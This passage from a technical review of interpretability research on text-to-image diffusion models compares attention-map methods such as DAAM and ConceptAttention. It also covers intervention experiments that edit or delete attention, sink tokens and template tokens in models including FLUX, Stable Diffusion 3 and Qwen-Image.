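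The table shows their results alongside those of Erel and colleagues, who used the same photographs and comparison code. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map ranks the object's pixels above the rest, without a threshold.

| Map | Accuracy | Mean IoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 78.5 | 64.6 | 88.8 |
| FLUX cross-attention baseline | 74.9 | 59.9 | 87.2 |
| FLUX weights of patches on the word | 80.6 | 64.0 | 87.2 |
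| ConceptAttention | 83.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 |
| FLUX weights, two hops | 84.1 | 70.2 | 94.3 |

ConceptAttention beats the cross-attention baseline by 11 points of mean IoU. The gap is wider on PASCAL VOC photographs with several classes of object, at 51.4 against 27.0. But the baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. Helbling and colleagues take its queries from the text and its keys from the image, so its weights show how much a word draws on each patch. DAAM instead uses patch-to-word weights, which show how much each patch draws on a word, the direction in which text shapes the image. *Seg4Diff* compared the two directions in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that patch-to-word maps covered whole objects, while word-to-patch maps tended to cover only parts. ConceptAttention's lead shrinks to 7 points when the baseline uses patch-to-word weights.

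The remaining gain implies that the output vectors hold location information that is missing from the attention weights on a single word. The word's written vector could contribute to this gain only by changing how much each head counts. Within one head, that vector is the same for every patch, so multiplying the weights by its length would rescale the map for "dragon" without changing its shape. The rest of the gain must come from what each patch received from other tokens, including other patches.

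Helbling and colleagues' ablations support the same conclusion. Comparing value vectors directly, before attention mixes them, gave a mean IoU of 29.8 percent. When the concept tokens could no longer take in information from the image, the score fell from 71.0 to 34.9 percent. A concept token apparently has to collect information from the image patches before it becomes useful for finding similar ones. A ConceptAttention map thus measures how closely a patch resembles a concept, rather than how much information the patch received from a word.

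Erel and colleagues, who treat attention weights as probabilities of hopping between tokens, did about as well using the weights alone. Like Helbling and colleagues, they used the last ten double-stream blocks. They added noise to the photographs up to $t = 0.5$, which leaves FLUX.1[schnell] two denoising steps, and averaged over both. They weighted each head by the second-largest eigenvalue of its attention matrix, which is larger when tokens form groups that mostly attend to their own members. This raised the score only slightly, from 70.0 percent with a plain average to 70.2. Using two hops instead of one raised it by 6 points. A third hop erased that gain, because the scores drift towards heavily connected tokens, which are usually in the background.

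The second hop adds evidence from other patches. Chakraborty and colleagues obtained a similar gain by spreading scores from confident patches to patches with similar vectors, which raised ConceptAttention's mean IoU on PASCAL VOC from 52.7 to 56.4 percent. Pooling evidence across similar patches seems to contribute a lot to a good outline, and this pooling happens among the image tokens.

Output vectors don't always locate objects better than attention weights, either. On six collections of photographs, Chakraborty and colleagues also compared ConceptAttention, run on FLUX, with *Seg4Diff*'s method, which reads the patch-to-word weights of one well-chosen layer in Stable Diffusion 3. ConceptAttention had the higher mean IoU on three collections. *Seg4Diff* had the higher mean IoU on the other three, including ADE20K, a set with 150 classes, where it led 35.0 to 22.2. *Seg4Diff* also had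 the higher mAP on all six. The two methods use different generators, so these results don't isolate the effect of using weights rather than outputs.

### How averaging changes a map

Drawing an attention map requires choosing heads, layers, denoising steps and a threshold. Suppose one head gives "mouse" weights of 0.8 on a patch showing the animal, 0.1 on a computer mouse and 0.1 on the desk. A second head gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With DAAM's threshold set at 0.4 of the maximum, or 0.18, the mask includes both the animal and the computer mouse. At 0.7 of the maximum it includes only the animal, and with the second head alone it would include only the computer mouse.

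In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that attention maps for the same word in the same picture can highlight different objects, depending on which heads are averaged. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, and scored each head by how often its queries matched words for one concept, such as animals, better than words for 33 others. They then generated an image for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and the model drew both an animal and a device. For the word "mouse", the average over the 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the average over the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device. DAAM, which uses all the heads, highlighted both.

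Park and colleagues also measured the effect on 100 generated pictures of single animals, using outlines from an automatic segmentation program as the reference. The mean IoU in percent depended on both the heads and the threshold:

| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
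| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is large. The gain over DAAM is less certain, because the team used the same 100 pictures to choose the number of heads, 30. At a threshold of 0.4, the best 20 heads scored 70.0 and the best 40 scored 74.1, both below DAAM.

The choice of layers can matter more than the choice of heads. Mean IoU dropped from 70.2 to 51.7 percent when Erel and colleagues took their two-hop maps from FLUX's single-stream blocks instead of the double-stream ones. *Seg4Diff* found that segmentation peaked at the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3, and that individual heads in that layer picked out separate parts of an object, such as the ears and legs of a bear. Chakraborty and colleagues found that ConceptAttention's scores rose and fell sharply from one FLUX block to the next. Noise also affects the results. Helbling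 and colleagues got their best maps at an intermediate noise level, and Chakraborty and colleagues got better results by averaging over three steps than by using one.

Which method ranks higher can depend on the metric. On PASCAL VOC, Chakraborty and colleagues reported a higher mAP for DAAM than for ConceptAttention (75.7 percent against 71.1) but a much lower mean IoU (5.9 percent against 52.7). The mAP is calculated separately for each concept's map. For the mean IoU, each pixel is assigned to the concept with the highest value, and DAAM's values for different words are not on a common scale. A map for "horse" can peak on the horse, but if another word has higher values everywhere, all of the horse's pixels are assigned to that word.

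Researchers chose most of these layers, noise levels and numbers of heads because they gave maps that look like outlines. This makes the maps' agreement with the finished picture weaker evidence, and we can infer little from it about the heads and layers that the researchers left out.

A sum over all steps also hides when a map took shape. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, a visual analytics system from 2026, still uses DAAM as its baseline for attributing image regions to words, but it keeps a separate map for every denoising step. It covers 60 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with 30 steps and the same 16 random starting points. For each step, the system rescales a word's map so that its values $p_t(i)$ sum to one and computes the entropy

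$$H_t = -\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ln p_t(i)$$

which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. It also tracks how far the map changes between steps, and shows where two words share a region and where one outweighs the other. In the system's example of a bird on a branch, the maps shifted a good deal in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. The timeline divides generation into four phases, but the designers fixed that number for the interface, so it is not a finding about the model.

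### From location to cause

Tang and colleagues reasoned that if DAAM is accurate, its maps should line up with the outlines of objects. They do, but they could line up for other reasons. A patch's query depends on what the patch already contains, so a patch that depicts part of a monkey may attend to "monkey" because the two match. The map will then locate the monkey correctly even if the word had its effect several steps earlier. DAAM weights early and late steps equally. Tang and colleagues found that all the steps improved the segmentation score, but attention at a late step could do that by matching the word to an object that was already there.

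ConceptAttention provides the clearest evidence that a token can have an accurate map without influencing the picture. No image token draws on its concept tokens, so they cannot affect the picture, yet they yield some of the most accurate maps in the table. DAAM's weights are different because the patches did receive something from the word in proportion to them, which makes some influence likely. But this argument rests on the architecture, and the map's overlap with the object adds little to it.

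A related problem is that ConceptAttention, *Seg4Diff* and the two-hop method all got their segmentation scores on noised photographs, which contained the objects before the model received any words. These scores therefore measure how well objects can be identified from the model's internal vectors. DAAM's original test and that of Park and colleagues are more relevant to image generation, because they used pictures that the model had generated from the prompt.

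*Seg4Diff* filled the entire text sequence of Stable Diffusion 3 with padding tokens and found that the attention maps for individual tokens still covered coherent regions, with different positions covering different objects. On COCO-Stuff photographs, these maps reached a mean IoU of 49.7 percent, compared with 46.1 for DiffCut, a method designed for segmentation without labels. The scoring was generous because it matched each true region to the best-fitting mask. The padding tokens may also have picked up image content through joint attention in earlier blocks. Whether or not they did, a dog-shaped map at a text position doesn't show that the prompt supplied any information about dogs.

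Attention maps are least informative about why a picture went wrong. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts naming two objects, half of them with closely related pairs such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the images for related pairs and 61 percent for the others. Overlap between the two words' maps predicted failure well. For related pairs, 72 percent of the images with low overlap were correct, compared with 10 percent of those with high overlap. Overlap is therefore useful for spotting a failure, but it may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the model draws only one animal, both words can match only that animal, so their maps will overlap.

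A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of the attention weights from the effect of the token vectors they are applied to. Tang and colleagues used the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", and the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. They then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and with "wooden" while making the model reuse the cross-attention weights from the first prompt, a technique from image editing. The shed turned grey or wooden to match the adjective. These are only a few hand-picked pictures, but the weights were the same in all of them, so the weights can't account for the difference. The broad map correctly showed that the adjective might affect the shed, but not whether the wood came from the token for "wooden" or from the token for "shed", whose vector the text encoder had already computed in the context of the whole prompt.

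## Experiments that change or delete attention during generation

A more direct way to find out what attention does is to change it during generation and look at the picture. The "rusty shovel" test did this in a few examples, by keeping the attention weights and changing the words. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues introduced the underlying technique in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). They used Imagen, a model that generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it. They intervened only in the first stage, which largely determines the composition. In a second run with an altered prompt, each head combines the cross-attention weights stored from the first run with the value vectors of the new words:

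$$\sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{old}}\, v_j^{\text{new}}$$

If "a red car" becomes "a red bus", the patches that drew on "car" now draw on "bus" to the same degree, so the bus tends to appear where the car was. The stored attention weights therefore influence where a word takes effect, and the new value vectors influence what appears there.

### Correcting attention to correct the picture

Image generators often draw only one of two objects named in a prompt. Attend-and-Excite (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by amplifying cross-attention to the neglected word during generation. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2025) reports the similarity between prompts such as "an orange chair and a blue clock" and automatic captions of the resulting images. The similarity was 0.76 for Stable Diffusion alone and 0.81 with Attend-and-Excite.

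Attend-and-Excite needs a person to choose the words to amplify. Kim and colleagues wanted to get the same information from the text encoder, and first asked why the maps go wrong. In "a black car and a white clock", the maps for "white" and "clock" should overlap and those for "car" and "clock" should not. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derived how much the maps of words $i$ and $j$ overlap in one head:

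$$\cos(A_i, A_j) \approx \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(k_i-k_j)^{\top} W^2 (k_i-k_j)\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the text encoder's output vector for word $i$, and $W^2$ depends on the head's matrices and on how much the image queries vary. The formula has no separate term for grammar, so two words with similar vectors get overlapping maps whether or not one describes the other. In the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an adjective's vector was no closer to its noun's vector than two unrelated nouns' vectors were to each other. The attention weights inside the encoder do reflect the grammar, since "clock" attends more to "white". Kim and colleagues suspect that little of this grammatical information reaches the output because the start-of-prompt token receives most of the attention, on average 20 times as much as any other token.

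Their correction compares the overlap of each pair of maps, $S_{ij}$, with the encoder's attention between the same two words, $T_{ij}$. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, it adjusts the latent to reduce the mismatch:

$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{z_t} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \rho_i \left| T_{ij}^{\gamma} - S_{ij}(z_t) \right|$$

The exponent $\gamma$ exaggerates the differences between strong and weak relations, $\rho_i$ gives later words more influence, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Kim and colleagues tested the method on the 4,000 prompts of TIFA, a benchmark in which a vision-language model answers questions about each picture. The score rose from 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method that used a separate grammar parser. Scores improved for colour, shape and activity, but the method still made counting errors.

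This is good evidence that attention maps are useful for control, but weaker evidence about what attention itself does, because the method never sets an attention weight. It changes the latent until the maps look right, and the latent also affects every other part of the network. The corrected maps may have produced the missing clock, or the altered latent may already have contained the beginnings of a clock, which then changed the maps.

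Other methods change attention directly. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) deals with prompts that make a model reproduce a memorised training image. It identifies "spikes", tokens whose highest attention from any image position is an outlier, and scales down their scores before the softmax. The model then copies the training image less while still following the prompt. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) ranked whole attention heads by their relevance to a concept, then checked the ranking by weakening the heads in that order. Adjusting the relevant heads also reduced misreadings of ambiguous words and helped with objects that the model tended to leave out.

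### Deleting words from the prompt

If a map correctly shows a word's influence, removing the word should change the picture in proportion to its attention. Kong, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023), using captioned photographs and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran the denoising process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate each photograph, then ran it forwards with one word missing from the caption. Usually most of the photograph stayed the same, and only the parts related to the missing word changed.

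Sometimes the picture did not change. One caption described a woman in a hospital bed, and the picture stayed the same without "bed", presumably because a hospital patient is likely to be in one. The word's attention map can still highlight the bed. Kong and colleagues concluded that attention to a word does not imply that the word affects the result.

As an alternative to the map, they measured how much the model's noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ at pixel $j$ changes when the word $y$ joins the rest of the caption, $c$, added up over all noise levels $\alpha$:

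$$\mathfrak{i}_j(x;y\,|\,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|c) - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|y,c)\big)_j^2\right] d\alpha$$

This quantity, an estimate of conditional mutual information, was a far better predictor of how much a photograph would change than the total attention from DAAM, the method of Tang and colleagues. At the level of single pixels, the two did about equally well when the change was local, and both did badly when a small caption edit changed the whole image. The new measure's overall advantage isn't surprising, since it already compares the model's predictions with and without the word. Its slightly worse performance at outlining objects, with a mean IoU of 33.6 percent against 35.4 for attention at the best setting, is more telling because it shows that a map can fit objects better and still be a worse guide to what deleting a word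 would do.

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, applied the deletion test to newly generated pictures and to individual heads. They recorded the cross-attention in Stable Diffusion, turned it into a map for each word, and generated the picture again from the same random seed with one word removed. Their "spike score" measures how much each head's distribution of contributions over the words changed between the two runs. They report systematic differences between heads and between denoising steps.

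Keeping the seed fixed removes chance differences between the two pictures, but deleting a word also changes how the rest of the prompt is encoded. Deleting "rusty" from "a rusty shovel in a clean shed" changes the vectors at "shovel" and "shed", because the text encoder mixes information between words, and it moves the later words up a position. A deletion therefore tests the word's total influence, including influence that reaches the picture through other words, whereas an attention map shows attention to one position. A high spike score also doesn't prove that a head caused the change. If one head causes the shovel to lose its rust, other heads will receive different patches at the next step, and their attention may shift as a result.

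### Deleting the most attended tokens

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, left the prompt alone and deleted tokens inside the attention layers. They wanted to know whether a diffusion model needs its attention sinks. For each head $r$, separately at every denoising step, they averaged the attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ tokens:

$$\bar A_j^{\,r} = \frac{A_{1j}^r + A_{2j}^r + \dots + A_{Nj}^r}{N}$$

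The few tokens with the highest averages, one or five in the main tests, are that head's sinks at that step. Under this definition, sinks can be anywhere in the sequence, which matters because the first token, the usual sink in language models, ranked highest in fewer than 0.2 percent of cases.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the top token's share of attention averaged 1.9 percent in layer 6, 9.5 percent in layer 12 and 5.1 percent in layer 18. The joint sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so 9.5 percent is at least 400 times an even split. Attention was most concentrated in the early denoising steps. Almost all of these attention sinks were text tokens (47,999 of 48,000 in one count).

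Wu and Summa intervened in two ways. On the score path, they added $\log\eta$ to a sink's score before the softmax, which multiplies its weight by $\eta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. To delete a sink completely, they subtracted 10,000 from its score. If a patch gives a sink 9.5 percent of its attention, complete deletion raises the remaining weights by only about 10 percent. On the value path, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the sink's value vector with zeros, the average of other vectors, or a blend of the original and replacement vectors.

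The main experiment used complete deletion on the 553 prompts of GenEval, with the same random seed for the unaltered and altered pictures of each prompt. One measure was CLIP-T, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt, which was about 0.33 for unaltered pictures. Another was the score from HPS-v2, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. A third was LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is zero if they are identical.

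| Deleted in each head | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

Wu and Summa had decided to treat changes in CLIP-T below 0.002 as negligible, and all three changes are smaller than that. The first and third also appear with the opposite sign elsewhere in the paper, which is another reason to treat them as zero. A separate check, in which a vision-language model answered questions about the pictures, also showed no loss. The small fall in HPS-v2 after deleting five tokens, however, was statistically significant.

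The pictures did change. Running the altered code with the deletion switched off gave pictures identical to the originals, pixel for pixel, so the deletion caused the differences. Wu and Summa also compared the pictures made with and without the deletion using FID, a distance between collections of images, and got values of 432 to 996. They call these values comparable to those from switching the sampling algorithm, but this understates the shift, since that switch gave only 331 and a new random seed gave 115.

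A comparison of sinks with random tokens on 64 prompts tested whether deleting any token would have had the same effect. This test used a stronger deletion, removing the same token from every head of layer 12. Deleting the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 for a random token. Deleting five tokens gave 0.436 for sinks and 0.104 for random tokens.

Sinks clearly affect the picture more than typical tokens do, but the experiment compared deleting equal numbers of tokens, not equal amounts of attention. A random token receives about 0.02 percent of the attention on average, and the top token probably receives hundreds of times as much. The sixfold difference may therefore reflect how much attention the deletion redirected rather than anything special about sinks. Deleting enough random tokens to remove the same amount of attention would help separate these explanations.

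SDXL gave similar results on 100 prompts. Wu and Summa deleted sinks in the middle block of its U-Net, first from attention among image tokens and then from cross-attention to text. CLIP-T changed by +0.0004 and −0.0003, respectively, and both intervals included zero. LPIPS was 0.045 and 0.077, so deleting text tokens again altered the picture more.

### What can steer a picture and what the prompt needs

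Attend-and-Excite improves pictures by raising attention to particular words, while Wu and Summa found that the most attended tokens could be deleted without harming the match to the prompt. These findings are compatible because they concern different properties. A token can steer the picture if changing the attention to it predictably changes what appears. It affects the details if deleting it changes how the picture looks, and it is necessary for following the prompt only if deleting it makes the picture match the prompt less well.

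A token can have any of these properties without the others. Raising attention to "bed" might well make a bed more prominent in the hospital picture, although the picture can include one without that word. The sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 affect the details but seem unnecessary for following most prompts. Similarly, reducing the spikes in memorised prompts moves the picture away from a training image, but the new picture still fits the prompt.

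The measured effect of an intervention on a token therefore depends on the score used. The same deletion in layer 12 has a clear effect as measured by LPIPS, but Wu and Summa detected none with CLIP-T. An attention map gives one number for each token and patch, so it can't represent both results. It also doesn't show how the image would change, for example whether deleting a sink would move the camera, change the colours or replace the background.

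### How far the suppression results reach

Wu and Summa deleted attention in at most three layers at a time. A token removed at layer 12 can still pass information to the image in earlier and later layers, so the experiment shows that the model can do without the sinks' contribution in the layers tested, but not in every layer. The evidence from the value path is even weaker, because it comes from 32 prompts and Wu and Summa checked that their sweeps worked by using the first token in the sequence, which is almost never a sink in this model.

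The null result for stronger deletions is also inconclusive. With 50 tokens deleted, the interval for CLIP-T ran from −0.008 to +0.004, which includes losses up to four times the margin Wu and Summa chose. HPS-v2 did detect a loss at this strength, 0.020 larger than the loss from deleting 50 random tokens.

CLIP-T is a coarse measure of whether a picture follows its prompt. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, so it might give almost the same score to a black car with a white clock and a white car with a black clock. The score would probably fall if many objects went missing. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a four-point rise on TIFA came with a rise of roughly 0.01 in the similarity between picture and prompt, well above Wu and Summa's margin. Missed errors in counting, position or colour assignment are a more serious concern. GenEval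 has its own scoring for such errors, but Wu and Summa used only its prompts.

Li and colleagues, who located the sinks in FLUX.1, did use GenEval's scoring. Removing three frequent sink positions throughout generation lowered the score from 67.1 to 64.8. Scores on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, rose slightly from 83.7 to 84.2. The GenEval drop is no sign of collapse. It could mean that sinks help a little with counting and placement, but a difference of two points is hard to interpret without error bars.

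They also deleted whole heads from another diffusion model, Z-Image. The GenEval score fell from 76.2 to 72.9 when they deleted the 50 heads that concentrate most strongly on one token, and to 74.0 when they deleted 50 random heads. Deleting a head removes everything it does, so a head can matter more than the token it attends to most.

Some image generators perform much worse without their sinks. Infinity-2B builds a picture from coarse to fine, and its first token represents the entire picture at the coarsest scale. When Li and colleagues removed this token from the start, the GenEval score fell from 64.6 to 11.4. When they removed it only from the fourth scale onwards, the score was 62.9, presumably because later tokens had already received the necessary information. This result also shows that a heavily attended token can contain important information. The study of template tokens by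 Li and colleagues likewise found that heavily attended tokens in Qwen-Image help preserve an object's identity.

It is unclear whether the tokens that Wu and Summa deleted were sinks in the usual sense. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, insist that a sink must also contain little information. Wu and Summa define sinks by attention alone, and their definition always selects a token, even in a head that spreads its attention widely. The selected tokens lay mostly in early text positions, but Wu and Summa did not establish whether these were padding, punctuation or words from the prompt. It would be unremarkable if deleting padding did no harm. But if the deleted token was "dog" and the dog still appeared, the model must have got the information from somewhere else, such as another text token or image patches that had already taken it up.

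## Experiments that trace where a word's meaning is stored

In an attention map for the prompt "an apple", the column labelled "apple" shows attention to one position in the text sequence. By the time an image patch attends to that position, the vector there may no longer encode the apple, or may encode other things too, because the text encoder has already mixed information between the words. In a model with joint attention, every block then changes the text vectors again. To find where the apple is encoded, researchers have moved vectors between positions, prompts and runs of the generator, and checked which moves change the object in the picture.

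### Inside the text encoder

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested text tokens one at a time in FLUX.1[schnell]. They used T5 to encode the whole prompt and, separately, a sequence of only padding. They then gave the generator the prompt's vectors at the positions under test and the padding vectors everywhere else. If only one position keeps its prompt vector, the image shows what the generator can draw from that token's vector alone. A vision-language model judged whether the images showed the object.

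T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican by itself. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "gate" was enough to produce the whole bridge. Kaplan and colleagues tested 3,891 words and fixed expressions from 1,053 prompts. In 89 percent of cases, at least one token produced the object by itself, and usually only one or two did. In items that span several tokens, 52 percent of the tokens did not produce the object, and most of these were redundant. When the redundant tokens were replaced with padding, 98 percent of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did, and the overall share of matching pictures rose from 84.1 to 87.6 percent. An attention map for "pelican" that averages over its three tokens therefore gives two thirds of the weight to tokens that can't produce a pelican by themselves.

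A token that fails the test may still contain information that the generator can't use. FLUX.1 drew a lamp from a token of "tuba", although a language decoder given the same vector described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. The test measures usable content, which is arguably the right thing to measure here, but a gap in the generator's knowledge can be mistaken for missing information in the token.

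To look for leakage between words, the team generated two images of each item, one from its vectors in the full prompt and one from vectors that T5 had computed for the item alone. For "a pool and a table", the vectors for "pool" produced a pool table when they came from the full prompt, but not when "pool" was encoded alone. Since only the encoding differed, T5 must have moved information from "table" to "pool". Words influenced each other in this way in 11 percent of cases. Some of this influence is desirable, as when "black" changes "bear" in "a black bear". A language model classed 31 percent of the influences as unintended, which would be about 3 percent of all cases, although an appendix gives 6.5 percent.

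Editing the text vectors before the generator runs can repair the leaks. Kaplan and colleagues collected 104 prompts that produced the wrong object, such as a standing zebra near a bus station that came out as a zebra crossing. They replaced the vectors of the affected words with those for the same words encoded alone, which corrected 85 percent of the cases. In those cases the error was already in the text vectors, so an attention map that highlighted the crossing for "zebra" would have correctly shown where the patches drew their information but would not have helped locate the error.

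CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, distributes meaning differently because each of its tokens can draw only on earlier ones. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, 55 percent of items had no token that could produce the object on its own, compared with 11 percent in FLUX.1. Where such a token existed, it was usually the item's last. The token that marks the end of the prompt was far more informative. Pictures generated from it alone matched the whole prompt in 62 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for the full set of tokens. The test overwrites this end token whenever it isolates a word, which may explain part of the 55 percent failure rate.

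### Padding that gains content during generation

These tests cover what the generator receives. Tokens that carry no useful information at that point can still gain some later through joint attention, and padding tokens are the obvious ones to check. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that T5 leaves nothing useful in the padding. When they replaced a prompt's padding with padding from an all-padding sequence, FLUX.1's images were almost unchanged.

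They then intervened inside the generator by running the full prompt and an all-padding prompt side by side. Before every attention block at every denoising step, they combined text tokens from the two runs. In one condition, the words came from the full prompt and the padding came from the all-padding prompt. Another condition reversed this, so the image tokens had access to the full prompt's padding but not its words. The table gives the average CLIP similarity of the resulting images to the normal image and to the prompt.

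| Text tokens kept from the full prompt | Similarity to normal picture | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Padding alone produced pictures that scored well above the empty baseline, so the padding tokens must have picked up information during generation. Much of it seems to concern appearance. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding gave a picture that had a cosy style but otherwise fitted the prompt poorly. Pictures made from the words alone matched the prompt as well as those made from the full set of tokens, but lost some visual detail. Toker and colleagues call such padding tokens registers, meaning tokens with little content of their own that a model uses to store information. They report the same role for padding in Stable Diffusion 3 but not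 in SDXL or Stable Diffusion 2, as expected for models where cross-attention leaves the text vectors fixed.

### The template tokens of Qwen-Image

The July 2026 study of Qwen-Image by Li and colleagues is the most detailed search for where a word's meaning is stored. Qwen-Image's text encoder reads the prompt inside a chat template. The generator receives the prompt tokens followed by five tokens left over from the template, which are the same for every prompt: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

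On the short prompts of GenEval, the five template tokens received 76 percent of the attention from image tokens to text, and each received 6.4 times as much as a prompt token. On DPG-Bench, where prompts are about ten times as long, their share fell to 29 percent, but each received 7.2 times as much attention as a prompt token. On GenEval, the marker that closes the user's turn was the most attended text token in 54 percent of combinations of head, layer and denoising step.

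Because the encoder places the template after the prompt, the five template tokens could contain a summary of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by combining the prompt tokens of one prompt with the template tokens of another. The picture followed the prompt tokens and differed only in details that the prompt had left open. They also averaged the template vectors over 100 GenEval prompts and used that average for 40 other prompts. They then compared the pictures made with and without the averaged vectors, using the vision model DINOv3 to represent each picture as a vector. The similarity between the two pictures' vectors had a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93.

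The mean is lower because a few pictures changed drastically. Some lost the object or showed the wrong number of objects, and the worst turned into a generic portrait of a person, which is also what Qwen-Image draws for an empty prompt. Most of these failures disappeared under classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. So the template tokens carry very little information about the prompt when they enter the generator, though for some prompts it is enough to affect the picture.

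### Turning an apple into a banana

If image tokens repeatedly took the object from the prompt tokens, the heads that attend most to those tokens should determine what appears. Li and colleagues tested this by transplanting heads between two runs, one for "An apple" and one for "A banana". They ranked all 1,440 heads of Qwen-Image by the attention that image tokens $I$ give to prompt tokens $P$,

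$$m_P^{\,r} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{j \in P} A_{ij}^{\,r}$$

and then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run.

When the team first copied the heads that attend most to the prompt, the apple turned into the default portrait rather than a banana. Starting with the heads that attend least to the prompt turned the apple into a banana after about 18 percent of the heads had been copied. Other pairs of prompts showed the same pattern.

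The first 270 heads in this second order are mostly at the two ends of the network, with 89 in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten, and 96 spread over the forty between. Copying only the early group changed the fruit cleanly, in either direction. Copying the middle group barely changed the picture, and copying the late group changed the fruit but with some distortion. The team concludes that the early blocks determine what the object is, the middle blocks pass that information on, and the late blocks refine it.

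The transplant is strong evidence that a head's attention to the prompt poorly predicts its effect on the object, but weaker evidence that the template tokens encode the object. A transplanted head brings its queries, keys and values at every token, including the image tokens, which may already represent a banana in the banana run. The 18 percent could therefore have transferred the fruit mainly through the image tokens.

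A further experiment in the appendix tests the prompt tokens and template tokens separately. The team copied the queries, keys and values of one group of tokens at a time, across all heads, in a growing number of blocks. Copying those of the prompt tokens left the apple nearly unchanged until almost every block had been swapped, while copying those of the template tokens disrupted the picture after only a fraction of the blocks. With the image tokens untouched, neither swap produced a banana, and both pushed the picture towards the default. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens seem to help preserve the apple, but it would be too strong to say the apple is stored there, because they can't turn it into a banana without the image tokens.

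### Blocking what the template tokens can read

The template tokens carry almost no information when they enter the generator, yet altering them disrupts the object, so they must gain relevant information inside the generator. To find its source, Li and colleagues masked the template tokens' attention to one group of tokens at a time, first in only the first block and then in progressively more blocks.

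With attention to the prompt tokens blocked, the apple remained largely intact. With attention to the image tokens blocked, it was gone once the mask covered the first two blocks. Blocking the image tokens in block 1 alone had little effect. That fits a simple sequence. At the start the image tokens contain only noise, so the template tokens have nothing to learn from them. During block 1 the image tokens take in the apple from the prompt, and in block 2 the template tokens can read it from the image tokens. The route would then be

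$$\text{prompt} \xrightarrow{\ \text{block 1}\ } \text{image} \xrightarrow{\ \text{block 2}\ } \text{template}$$

with image tokens in later blocks drawing on the template tokens to retrieve the object. The attention weights suggest a delay before that happens. Attention from image tokens to template tokens is close to zero in block 1, reaches half of its later level only at block 11 and peaks around block 20. If the template tokens attracted attention simply because of the vectors they bring from the encoder, one would expect it from the first block.

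Part of the result might only reflect how much attention each mask removes. "An apple" has two prompt tokens, while the image tokens fill a whole grid, so blocking the image tokens may remove far more of a template token's attention. The object might then collapse because the template vectors become abnormal, not because they lack information about the apple. However, blocking attention in block 1 alone has only a mild effect, which counts against this explanation because that mask presumably removes a large share of attention too. It would help to know whether restoring normal vectors at the template tokens brings the apple back.

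The first arrow also has less direct support than the second. The masks restricted what template tokens could read, but they did not stop the image tokens from reading the prompt after block 1. The claim that the prompt has already had its effect by then is an inference from the timing. The team also ran the masking and transplant tests on a version of the model distilled to work in two denoising steps, and used only one. This keeps the noise level fixed and makes the results easier to interpret, but it means no later step can correct errors caused by the interventions. In normal generation, the model receives the original text vectors again at every step. After the first step, the image tokens already contain a partly formed apple, so the template tokens could get information about it from them as early as block 1.

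### Removing heads from normal generation

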